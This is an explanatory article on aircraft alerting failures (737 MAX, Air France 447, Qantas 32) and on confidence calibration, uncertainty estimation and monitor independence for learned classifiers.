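The FAA certified the smallest MAX model, the MAX 7, in August 2026. The FAA (2026) wrote that changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system addressed NTSB recommendations, but it didn't specify which ones. Changes to one Boeing model bear most directly on A-19-10 and don't supply the general test methods and diagnostic standards that A-19-13 to A-19-16 call for.

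### The message that Air France 447 did not show

A more modern alerting display than the 737's doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 as Air France flight 447 had an electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM), a screen that lists failures in text and shows the steps of the relevant procedures.

At 2:10:05, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and several monitors reacted almost instantly. One set of computers detected that the measured speeds differed. Another set detected a sudden drop in several of those speeds and switched the flight controls to a mode with fewer protections. The autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected.

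The crew received messages about these consequences, but no message that the computers had rejected the speed data. That information would have led them to the right procedure. The aircraft's monitors had detected the inconsistency, but the display did not show it.

More messages followed, and none identified the airspeed problem. The ECAM kept re-sorting them by priority, so the text changed quickly as the pilots tried to read it. Reading took time and attention away from flying. On the main flight display, two green guidance bars disappeared and came back several times as the computers' checks failed and passed. Because the bars were supposed to disappear when their data were bad, their return could make the guidance seem trustworthy.

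According to the NTSB, the French investigators concluded that the messages had not helped the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect what they saw with a procedure. They recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases. The response was rated only "partially adequate", and the matter was closed by February 2019.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in one of the two engines on the left wing. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that fragments went through the wing and cut about 650 wires. The damage affected the hydraulics, electrical power, fuel system, brakes, flight controls and the other three engines.

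The crew heard two bangs, and the ECAM displayed an overheat warning for the engine, followed by many messages about other systems. The captain flew the aircraft while the first officer began the procedures. The overheat procedure required him to reduce the engine's thrust to idle and watch the engine for 30 seconds. During that time, a fire warning appeared for a second or two. Then the overheat warning came back and the 30-second wait started again.

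The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport while they dealt with the messages. They told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50. They landed safely roughly an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed.

The messages took up so much of the pilots' attention that they had trouble taking in other information. Cabin crew saw wing damage and leaking fuel and tried to call the captain, but the pilots did not respond. The airline texted the cockpit about the many failure reports it was receiving, but the pilots only had time to acknowledge the message. They learned of the leak when one of them went into the cabin, where an off-duty Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger showed him the tail camera view on the entertainment system.

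The pilots also did not follow every procedure on the screen. A procedure for a single fuel fault cannot account for a hole in the wing. When a series of fuel messages appeared, the pilots chose not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact.

The software for calculating the landing distance had a similar problem. The pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight. For each failed system, the program increased the distance and added a safety margin to allow for differences in pilots' technique. With nine margins added, the runway appeared too short and the program gave no result. When the pilots entered the actual weight, which was about 41 tonnes higher, the program applied the margin only once and calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare. They stopped about 150 metres from the end. The ATSB judged the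 calculation overly conservative and listed it as a safety issue.

### Why one crew could work through the messages

The Qantas crew had far more time than the others. In 50 minutes, a crew can read each message, discuss it and decide to ignore the procedure. Air France 447 hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and even an accurate list of messages may be too long to use in that time.

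They had this time because the aircraft could stay in the air without constant effort from the crew. The autopilot still worked, and the captain used it while the others dealt with the ECAM. In later simulator tests, pilots kept control with every fuel imbalance they tried. On the MAX flights, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to counter each movement while trying to find its cause.

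Five pilots were in the Qantas cockpit, because a check captain was in training and another captain was supervising him. The five had more than 72,000 flying hours between them. The captain and first officer did the main work, while the others calculated the landing distance and inspected the damage from the cabin. An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls to do all of this.

The cause was also easier to find because the two bangs and the first message both pointed to an engine, and pilots know that a burst engine can damage other systems. On the other flights, the crews saw and heard nothing that identified the faulty sensor.

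The Qantas crew had all these advantages at once, so their flight can't show which one mattered most. The two Lion Air flights are a better comparison because the aircraft and the fault were the same. On the earlier flight, the column shook from take-off to landing and the airspeed and altitude readings kept disagreeing. Disconnecting the stabilizer motor fixed neither problem, but it stopped the aircraft from pushing its own nose down. It seems that the crew could cope with a cockpit full of false alerts once the aircraft was stable. This is only one pair of flights with different pilots, but it suggests that designers should first stop a bad reading from moving the controls and then tidy up the messages.

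### Ordering, suppressing and diagnosing

The simplest remedy for a cascade of alerts is to show the most urgent one first. Designers assign each condition a priority in advance, and the display sorts active alerts by priority. This works well when the alerts are true and few of them change. On Air France 447 the order kept changing, and on Qantas 32 a brief fire warning restarted a procedure. A display could reduce these disruptions by keeping a message in place for a minimum time unless something much more dangerous happens.

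Sorting by urgency has a more basic weakness, which is that a false alert ranks as high as a true one. An impending stall is one of the most urgent conditions in flight. On the 737 MAX, a list sorted by urgency would have put the false stall warning above the airspeed and altitude alerts, which correctly showed that readings from the two sides of the aircraft disagreed.

Designers can also suppress alerts caused by a fault that has already been reported. They first map which systems depend on which inputs. When a monitor detects a fault in an input, the display holds back the alerts that the fault is expected to cause. If a generator fails, for example, the display might show the generator failure and leave out the equipment that has lost power.

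But these two kinds of cascade need different treatment. On the MAX, the stall warning was false, so pilots would have lost nothing if it had been hidden. On Qantas 32, the brakes really were damaged and fuel was leaking. If the display had shown only one message about the engine, the crew would not have known that they needed a longer runway. A secondary alert is safe to hide only if it is false, or if it is true but requires nothing further from the crew. Other secondary alerts can move lower on the screen, where pilots can still find them.

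Hiding alerts also leaves other systems using the bad data. Even if the MAX's display had suppressed every secondary alert, MCAS would still have used the faulty reading to push the nose down. Rejecting the reading before other systems receive it is better because it prevents both the false alerts and the false commands.

A root-cause message tells the crew what has failed, so the monitor has to diagnose the fault as well as detect it, and the diagnosis may be wrong. Even a plausible diagnostic rule could be dangerous. On Air France 447 and the MAX flights, the airspeeds disagreed and there was a stall warning. Suppose designers had concluded from the MAX crashes that a stall warning is probably false when the airspeeds disagree, and had programmed the display to suppress it. That rule would have removed a true warning on Air France 447, where the wing really did stall. The A330 already had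 a rule with a similar effect, since its stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled.

The cost rule for setting thresholds can also be applied to suppression. Let q be the probability that a secondary alert reports a separate, real danger, even though the monitor has diagnosed a root cause that would explain it. Hiding the alert has a lower expected cost than showing it only if:

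q × C(missed danger) < (1 − q) × C(distraction)

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as distracting the crew, the monitor should suppress an alert only when there is a more than 99% chance that the crew can safely ignore it. This favours suppressing minor alerts but keeping warnings of stalls, fires and nearby terrain, unless there is independent evidence that those warnings are false.

### The new alerts on the 737 MAX

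Boeing's new angle-of-attack system for the MAX combines several of these remedies. It is meant to simplify what the crew sees and suppress false warnings, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026).

The system has five software monitors, which compare each vane's behaviour with what is expected at that stage of flight. A healthy vane briefly rotates to a high value at lift-off, and the airflow should turn it back to near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A vane hit by a bird may swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. When a monitor finds something unexpected, it blocks the reading or replaces it with a default value. The pilots' main displays then show "AOA FAIL" and identify the left or right vane. At present, a pilot with the same problem has to go through a long checklist.

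Boeing tested the monitors by simulating failures in flight, and its test pilot reports that the monitors caught them. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for vane failures, and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that have already happened, though it comes from the manufacturer. Boeing's account gives no figure for how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. Even one such error in 100,000 flights would mean ten false "AOA FAIL" messages per million flights, each removing a good reading.

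If the monitors miss a fault, pilots will have a switch that stops the control column from shaking. Canada's regulator required it when the MAX returned to service in 2020, because the constant noise and vibration made the aircraft harder to fly safely. Pilots must judge whether the warning is false, and they could silence a true one. Damaged aircraft can still give true warnings. The Qantas A380 gave two low-energy alerts on its final approach, both of which the ATSB found genuine, and the captain added thrust each time.

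The new equipment came from a compromise over cockpit alerts. In 2020, after the two crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required aircraft certified after a deadline to have modern alerting systems. Boeing resisted the rule because it wanted all MAX models to have the same system, according to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*. The safety argument for this is that pilots who switch between models benefit from seeing the same alerts, but it also meant certifying new models with an older system. In December 2022, Congress waived the deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and instead required Boeing to retrofit safety improvements to the fleet, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

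The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the amended law. The general rule on alerting systems now covers aircraft whose makers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020. For the MAX, the law requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalents. Starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for any MAX whose design lacks these features. Starting three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

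The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The deadlines therefore fall in October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives the same months. FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* tells airlines to expect instructions for installing the hardware, and notes that the law requires Boeing, as the type certificate holder, to pay for it. Until an airline modifies an aircraft, its pilots will still have to work out for themselves that a shaking column and disagreeing airspeeds may come from one faulty vane.

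## What a learned system's confidence score measures

To use the cost rule with a learned system, a designer has to treat a confidence score of 97% as a 3% chance of error. This is safe only if someone has compared the scores with how often the outputs are right, in conditions like those the system will operate in.

### From internal scores to a percentage

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training. The last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no unit. The softmax function turns the logits into percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by the total:

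confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose a car's camera sends an image to a classifier that knows three classes:

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| Cyclist | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Road sign | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

The classifier outputs "pedestrian" with a confidence of 84.4%. Its three scores add up to 100%, as probabilities would, but they are calculated without checking how often the classifier is right.

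The percentage is only weakly related to the evidence. If all three logits were 10 lower, the confidence would still be 84.4%, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. An image that matches none of the classes well can therefore get the same score as a clear picture of a pedestrian. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 would raise the confidence to 98%, but the output would still be "pedestrian".

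Training tends to push the logits apart. Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the confidence it gives to the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence can still reduce the penalty. Its confidence on new inputs rises too, but its accuracy on them doesn't keep up.

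### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the outputs with confidence p are right in a share p of cases:

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this for every possible value of p, so researchers group predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

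ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

The table works this out for 1,000 invented predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 53 | 53% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 70–80% | 150 | 75% | 105 | 70% | 5 | 0.75 |
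| 80–90% | 250 | 85% | 195 | 78% | 7 | 1.75 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 97% | 370 | 92.5% | 4.5 | 1.80 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 5 percentage points. This classifier is overconfident, because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in every bin. An operator who believed the scores in the top bin would expect 12 errors among the 400 predictions, but there are 30.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the outcome's overall rate for every input. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gave every patient a 7% risk would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help staff decide whom to examine. The ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared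 difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, which penalizes both miscalibrated and uninformative scores.

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling. Developers divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before they apply softmax:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 lowers the top confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the logits in the example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 84.4% to 62.9%. Developers choose T by running the finished network on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training, and picking the value that minimizes the penalty used in training.

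Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number worked surprisingly well. Small networks of the kind researchers studied in 2005 were fairly well calibrated, but the larger ones of 2017 typically had an ECE between 4 and 10 points. The worst, a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.3. More flexible methods with thousands of adjustable numbers did worse on tasks with many classes because they fitted the quirks of the calibration set.

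Dividing an input's logits by a positive number can't change their order. If a classifier labels a cyclist "pedestrian", it will give the same label at any temperature, only with a different percentage. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other method in a broad family of linear adjustments leaves every label unchanged. Because temperature scaling keeps the labels the same, developers can recalibrate a classifier without testing its accuracy again, but they can't use it to correct mistakes.

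Calibration can also make a classifier overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every output 100% confident. A classifier that is right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of making no errors on a set of 50 examples. One safeguard they suggest is to keep the temperature at 1 or above, so that the adjustment can lower confidence but not raise it.

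### Noisy inputs and missing training data

A classifier may be unsure because the input is ambiguous. If fog hides the lower half of a figure at the roadside, the image may not contain enough information to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of relevant training data. A sharp image of a person on an electric unicycle can be hard to classify if the training set contained no similar images.

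These two kinds of doubt require different actions, but an operator can't distinguish them from a single confidence score. When the input is ambiguous, the operator should try to get a better one, for example by cleaning the lens, slowing down until the figure is closer, or checking another sensor. A radiologist might repeat a blurred X-ray. When the training data lack similar cases, a second sharp image will probably give the same unreliable answer. The operator should then judge the case without the system's output, and the developers should collect more examples.

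Some methods try to give the two kinds of doubt separate numbers, but the results are hard to trust. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used methods overstate the doubt due to the data and understate the doubt due to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which the supposed measure of noise and the supposed measure of missing knowledge were about equally good at picking out unfamiliar inputs, and about equally good at predicting where human labellers would disagree. A designer who used these numbers to trigger separate "poor image" and "unfamiliar object" alerts could easily send the operator to clean the lens when the problem was an unfamiliar object.

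### Ensembles

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the deep ensemble, the best-known attempt to measure both kinds of doubt. Developers train several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and average their predictions. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer but may give different answers where they don't, and this disagreement is a sign of missing knowledge.

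When each network estimates a quantity, such as a distance, it can also estimate the variance of its own error. The total variance is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their estimates

For example, three networks might estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. In fog, they estimate 49, 50 and 51 metres, each with a standard deviation of 8 metres. The average of their variances is 64 and the variance between their estimates is 0.7, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the image. Behind a trailer of an unfamiliar shape, they estimate 35, 50 and 65 metres, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The average variance is now 9 and the variance between estimates is 150. Each network gives a narrow range, so the problem is visible only when their estimates are compared.

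An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one. Ovadia and colleagues found that five were enough for most of the benefit. The networks also learn from the same examples, so they can all give the same wrong answer. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble was the best calibrated of four methods, yet on heavily corrupted photographs it was right only 57.5% of the time and its ECE was about 21 points.

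### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and chooses the set so that it contains the right one with a stated frequency, called the coverage. It works with any classifier. For a coverage of 90%, the simplest version has three steps:

1. Take a calibration set, say 999 labelled examples, and record for each one how far the confidence in the correct class fell short of 100%.
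2. Sort these shortfalls and find the 900th smallest. Say it is 90 points.
3. For each new input, include every class whose shortfall is 90 points or less, which here means every class with a confidence of at least 10%.

The camera image would give the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, since "road sign" has a confidence of only 4.2%. A driver or a braking system can act on this set without knowing which of the two the object is. A set containing all three classes would give them nothing to act on.

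If the new input is the same kind of case as the 999 calibration examples, its shortfall is equally likely to fall in any position when all 1,000 shortfalls are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, which gives the coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, but poor scores make the sets larger.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. This condition fails when a hospital calibrates on images from one scanner and then uses another, or when a car drives into a snowstorm. The sets may then contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time, and the procedure does not detect this.

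Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 894 of the other 980 patients but only 6 of these 20, overall coverage is exactly 90%, while coverage for the rare disease is 30%. Designers can calibrate each class separately, but they need enough examples of each one. Guaranteeing 99% coverage for a disease takes at least 99 labelled cases of it. With fewer, the procedure can guarantee that coverage only by including the disease in every set.

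### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold its output when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This is called abstention or selective classification. Designers describe the result with a curve that plots the error rate among the answered cases against the share of cases answered. The 1,000 predictions in the calibration table give these points:

| Minimum confidence to answer | Share answered | Errors among the answers |
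|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.7% |
| 60% | 90% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 80% | 16.3% |
| 80% | 65% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 40% | 7.5% |

The curve depends only on whether wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a good curve. Calibration matters when a designer wants to estimate the error rate from the score instead of measuring it.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports results for an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ensemble misclassified about 18% of all images. When it answered only the 80% with the highest confidence scores, its error rate fell to 8.5%. To reach 5%, it had to leave 32% of the images unanswered.

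Someone has to handle each case the system leaves unanswered, so abstention has the same trade-off as an alert threshold. A person who receives a third of all cases may have little time for each. Abstention also fails if wrong answers get high confidence scores. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with DNA from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right.

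### Calibration after the conditions change

The DNA test is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained on. Guo and colleagues had assumed that these inputs were alike. Ovadia and colleagues tested the effect of shift by adding blur, noise and other distortions to photographs, and by scrambling some of the data that a third set of networks used to predict clicks on advertisements. The table gives the median ECE, in percentage points, across the altered versions of each dataset.

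| Dataset | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Criteo (clicks on advertisements) | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Ensembles did best on the photographs but did not help with the advertisements, where temperature scaling made the scores worse. With every method, calibration got worse as the distortions got stronger. Good calibration on the original data did not usually carry over to the altered data.

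Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer vision networks are instead underconfident on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, meaning they are right more often than their scores imply. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. Distorting the images lowered these networks' accuracy more than their confidence, so the gap between the two shrank at first. Temperature scaling removed this benefit and, on the two strongest levels of distortion, raised the ECE of another recent network, EVA, by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

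This protection did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions and distorted the images, calibration error again rose along with classification error. They attribute the difference to training, because the networks had been trained beforehand on vast numbers of ordinary photographs but on relatively few medical images.

Temperature scaling caused similar trouble with real hospital data. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays from one hospital system, and tested them on X-rays from another. The networks seemed underconfident on the original data, so the fitted temperatures were all below 1 and raised confidence. On the new data, scaling raised average confidence in wrong answers for all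 four combinations of network and condition, for example from 72% to 76% for one network's errors about fluid. The ECE barely changed.

The study is small, and the researchers fitted the temperatures on only 202 images. Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard would have left the scores unchanged. High confidence in wrong answers doesn't by itself prove miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on 5% of the outputs it rates at 95%. But the results show how little the ECE can reveal about errors. For one network's judgements about collapsed lungs, the ECE on the new data was only 2.2 points, while the average confidence in its wrong answers was 83%.

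The broadest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It covers 420 networks trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, new places and different patient populations. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated after a shift than those trained from scratch. Ensembles helped further, especially when the researchers calibrated each network before averaging. For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary examples, also helped. However, methods that improved calibration after a shift often worsened it on familiar data.

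Other results are much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models for satellite images, the ECE under heavy cloud was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after it. Developers also cannot easily tell in advance which calibration method will work best. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods on eight medical models that combine images and text. For most models of eye disease, the ranking on familiar data predicted the ranking on data from elsewhere poorly or not at all.

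In driving, a detector has the added problem of finding objects as well as naming them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, notes that a shift in the data can make them overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the object's type and size and the region of the image. A single correction applied to every score can't fix overconfidence in some cases and underconfidence in others.

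In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the temperature for each detection. They record the network's internal representations of objects that it detected correctly in training. In use, they measure how closely each new detection resembles these and adjust its confidence accordingly. They report better calibration than standard methods on both familiar and shifted data, for cameras and laser sensors. Roschewitz and colleagues had tried a related method on image classifiers. It helped considerably on mammograms, made little difference on several datasets and sometimes made calibration worse on tissue samples.

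Developers can now reduce calibration error on large photograph collections to one or two percentage points, provided the test images resemble the calibration set. If conditions change and the images no longer resemble that set, the error may stay that small or reach 40 points. Developers need labelled examples from the new conditions to measure it, and they often don't have them when the change happens.

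### What a 5-point error does to a 1% threshold

If missing a wrong output is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should alert the operator when the probability of a wrong output exceeds about 1%, which corresponds to a classifier confidence below 99%. A calibration error of 5 percentage points is five times as large as that 1% threshold.

An error's effect depends on its direction. For example, in a set of 10,000 outputs with the same score, each false alarm might count as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 100.

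| | Scores too confident | Scores not confident enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error according to the score | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| True chance of error | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| What the monitor does | Stays silent | Alerts every time |
| Result | 550 misses | 9,990 false alarms and 10 hits |
| Cost | 55,000 | 9,990 |
| Cost of the opposite choice | 9,450 | 1,000 |

In the first case, the operator gets no alert about 550 wrong outputs, although the scores implied there would be only 50. In the second, only one alert in 1,000 is true, so operators would probably soon learn to ignore the alerts.

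An ECE of 5 points is an average, so individual scores can be off by more or less than that. The gap may lie entirely among outputs with a confidence of 60% or 70%, which would trigger an alert anyway, or it may be concentrated just above 99%, where it is most harmful. The usual calculation can't distinguish these cases. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so their top bin ran from 93.3% to 100% and mixed outputs that should trigger an alert with outputs that should not.

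Designers therefore need to measure calibration close to the threshold, which takes a lot of data because errors there are rare. If 1% of outputs with scores near 99% are wrong, a sample of 1,000 such outputs will contain about 10 errors, but chance alone could produce 4 or 16. Estimating the error rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labelled outputs with scores in that range. A calibration set of 202 images would contain about two errors even if every image had a score near 99%.

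A designer can also ignore the percentages and choose a threshold by counting misses and false alarms on local data, as hospitals have to do with the Epic sepsis score. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but the counts apply only to the conditions in which they were collected. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about two earlier studies of object detectors. Both studies tuned their thresholds on data like the training images and then tested them under different conditions, so neither could guarantee a miss rate under the new conditions. In one, most of the detector's errors in those conditions were missed objects. In the other, which tested street scenes in fog, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather.

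## Why a system may be unable to tell that it is wrong

Someone has to label each output as right or wrong afterwards to count misses and false alarms. Those labels don't exist while the system is running, so a monitor has to detect errors from what it can measure at the time. A system can detect that it is wrong only if something it computes differs between its right and wrong outputs. Engineers can often find such a quantity for a broken sensor, but there may not be one for a learned system's mistakes.

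### What a monitor needs

A monitor is useful only if it uses information that the function it checks does not, or fails in different circumstances from that function. A second angle-of-attack vane can reveal many faults in the first. If a bird bends one vane, the other still measures the airflow, and the system can detect the fault when the two readings differ by more than a preset number of degrees. The comparison fails if both vanes freeze at the same angle, because their readings then agree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables both a function and the check on it.

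The runway detector that marks a stretch of motorway as a runway first turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features. These record patterns, such as long parallel edges, that helped the network classify the training examples. The network's last layer calculates the logits from these features, so the answer and the confidence come from the same numbers. If the motorway produces nearly the same features as a runway, the detector will label it a runway with high confidence.

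Let f(x) be the features that a network extracts from image x, and let s be any score that a monitor calculates from those features. If f(motorway) = f(runway), then s(f(motorway)) = s(f(runway)) whatever the formula for s, so recalibrating the scores can't separate the two images. To tell them apart, the monitor needs information that the network discarded or never received.

| What the monitor uses | Errors it cannot detect |
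|---|---|
| The confidence score | Inputs with the same score as a correct case |
| The features | Inputs with the same features as a correct case |
| The camera image | Scenes that look the same to the camera |
| The image and a second type of sensor | Scenes that look the same to both |

A monitor may have the information it needs to detect an error but be unable to use it. A picture of a motorway may show lorries, but a second network monitoring the first will not use them if nothing in its training made lorries relevant. If developers train both networks on the same pictures, the second may rely on the same parallel edges as the first.

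### How shared causes weaken a monitor

Suppose a system is wrong on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If a monitor catches 90% of the errors, 1 input in 10,000 still produces an error without an alert. But the 90% may have been measured on faults that engineers can easily create, such as a blurred lens or a disconnected camera. If the monitor catches only 40% of the errors that occur in real use, 6 inputs in 10,000 produce an error without an alert.

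For example, a system might make 1,000 errors in a million inputs. Its monitor might catch 360 of the 400 errors whose causes don't affect it, but only 40 of the other 600, which come from inputs that mislead the monitor too.

Another monitor of the same kind would barely help. It might catch 36 of the 40 remaining errors in the first group but would miss the same 560 in the second.

| Monitoring | Errors without an alert, per million inputs |
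|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| One monitor that catches 90% of errors | 100 |
| Two such monitors that fail independently | 10 |
| One monitor that shares causes with the system, as above | 600 |
| Two monitors that share the same causes | 564 |
| One monitor that shares causes, plus an independent check that catches 50% | 300 |

A mediocre check with its own source of information catches far more errors than a second copy of a monitor that performs excellently in tests. Operators can't see this difference, because a monitor is silent both when it misses an error and when there is no error to detect. Operators who rely (in Meyer's sense) on that silence would face six times the risk they expected from the 90% figure.

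### Programs that failed together

Shared mistakes also occur in conventional software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and a voting program takes the majority answer. If two programs fail independently and each is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, both will be wrong on only 1 in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

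The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. One program failed on 97 tests, and a program from the other university also failed on 94 of them. The second program failed on only 0.23% of all tests, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure. Comparing their outputs might still have caught some of the 94, since two programs can give different wrong results for the same input.

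About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required the programs to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do when the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson blamed a gap in the programmers' understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

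The experiment was limited to a single problem and to programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. The researchers concluded that using several versions may still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicts.

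Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability the most critical systems need. A target of one failure in a billion hours, for instance, means one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. The million tests in the 1986 experiment represented about 20 years, based on the researchers' estimate of how often unusual events occur.

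Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. Programs from the same model could contain the same misunderstanding, so cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent.

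### Three cameras on one runway

A recent aviation study shows how the same problem could arise with learned components. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centre line after touchdown. "DAL A" is the strictest of aviation's five design assurance levels. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A flight management computer combines the three sets of estimates.

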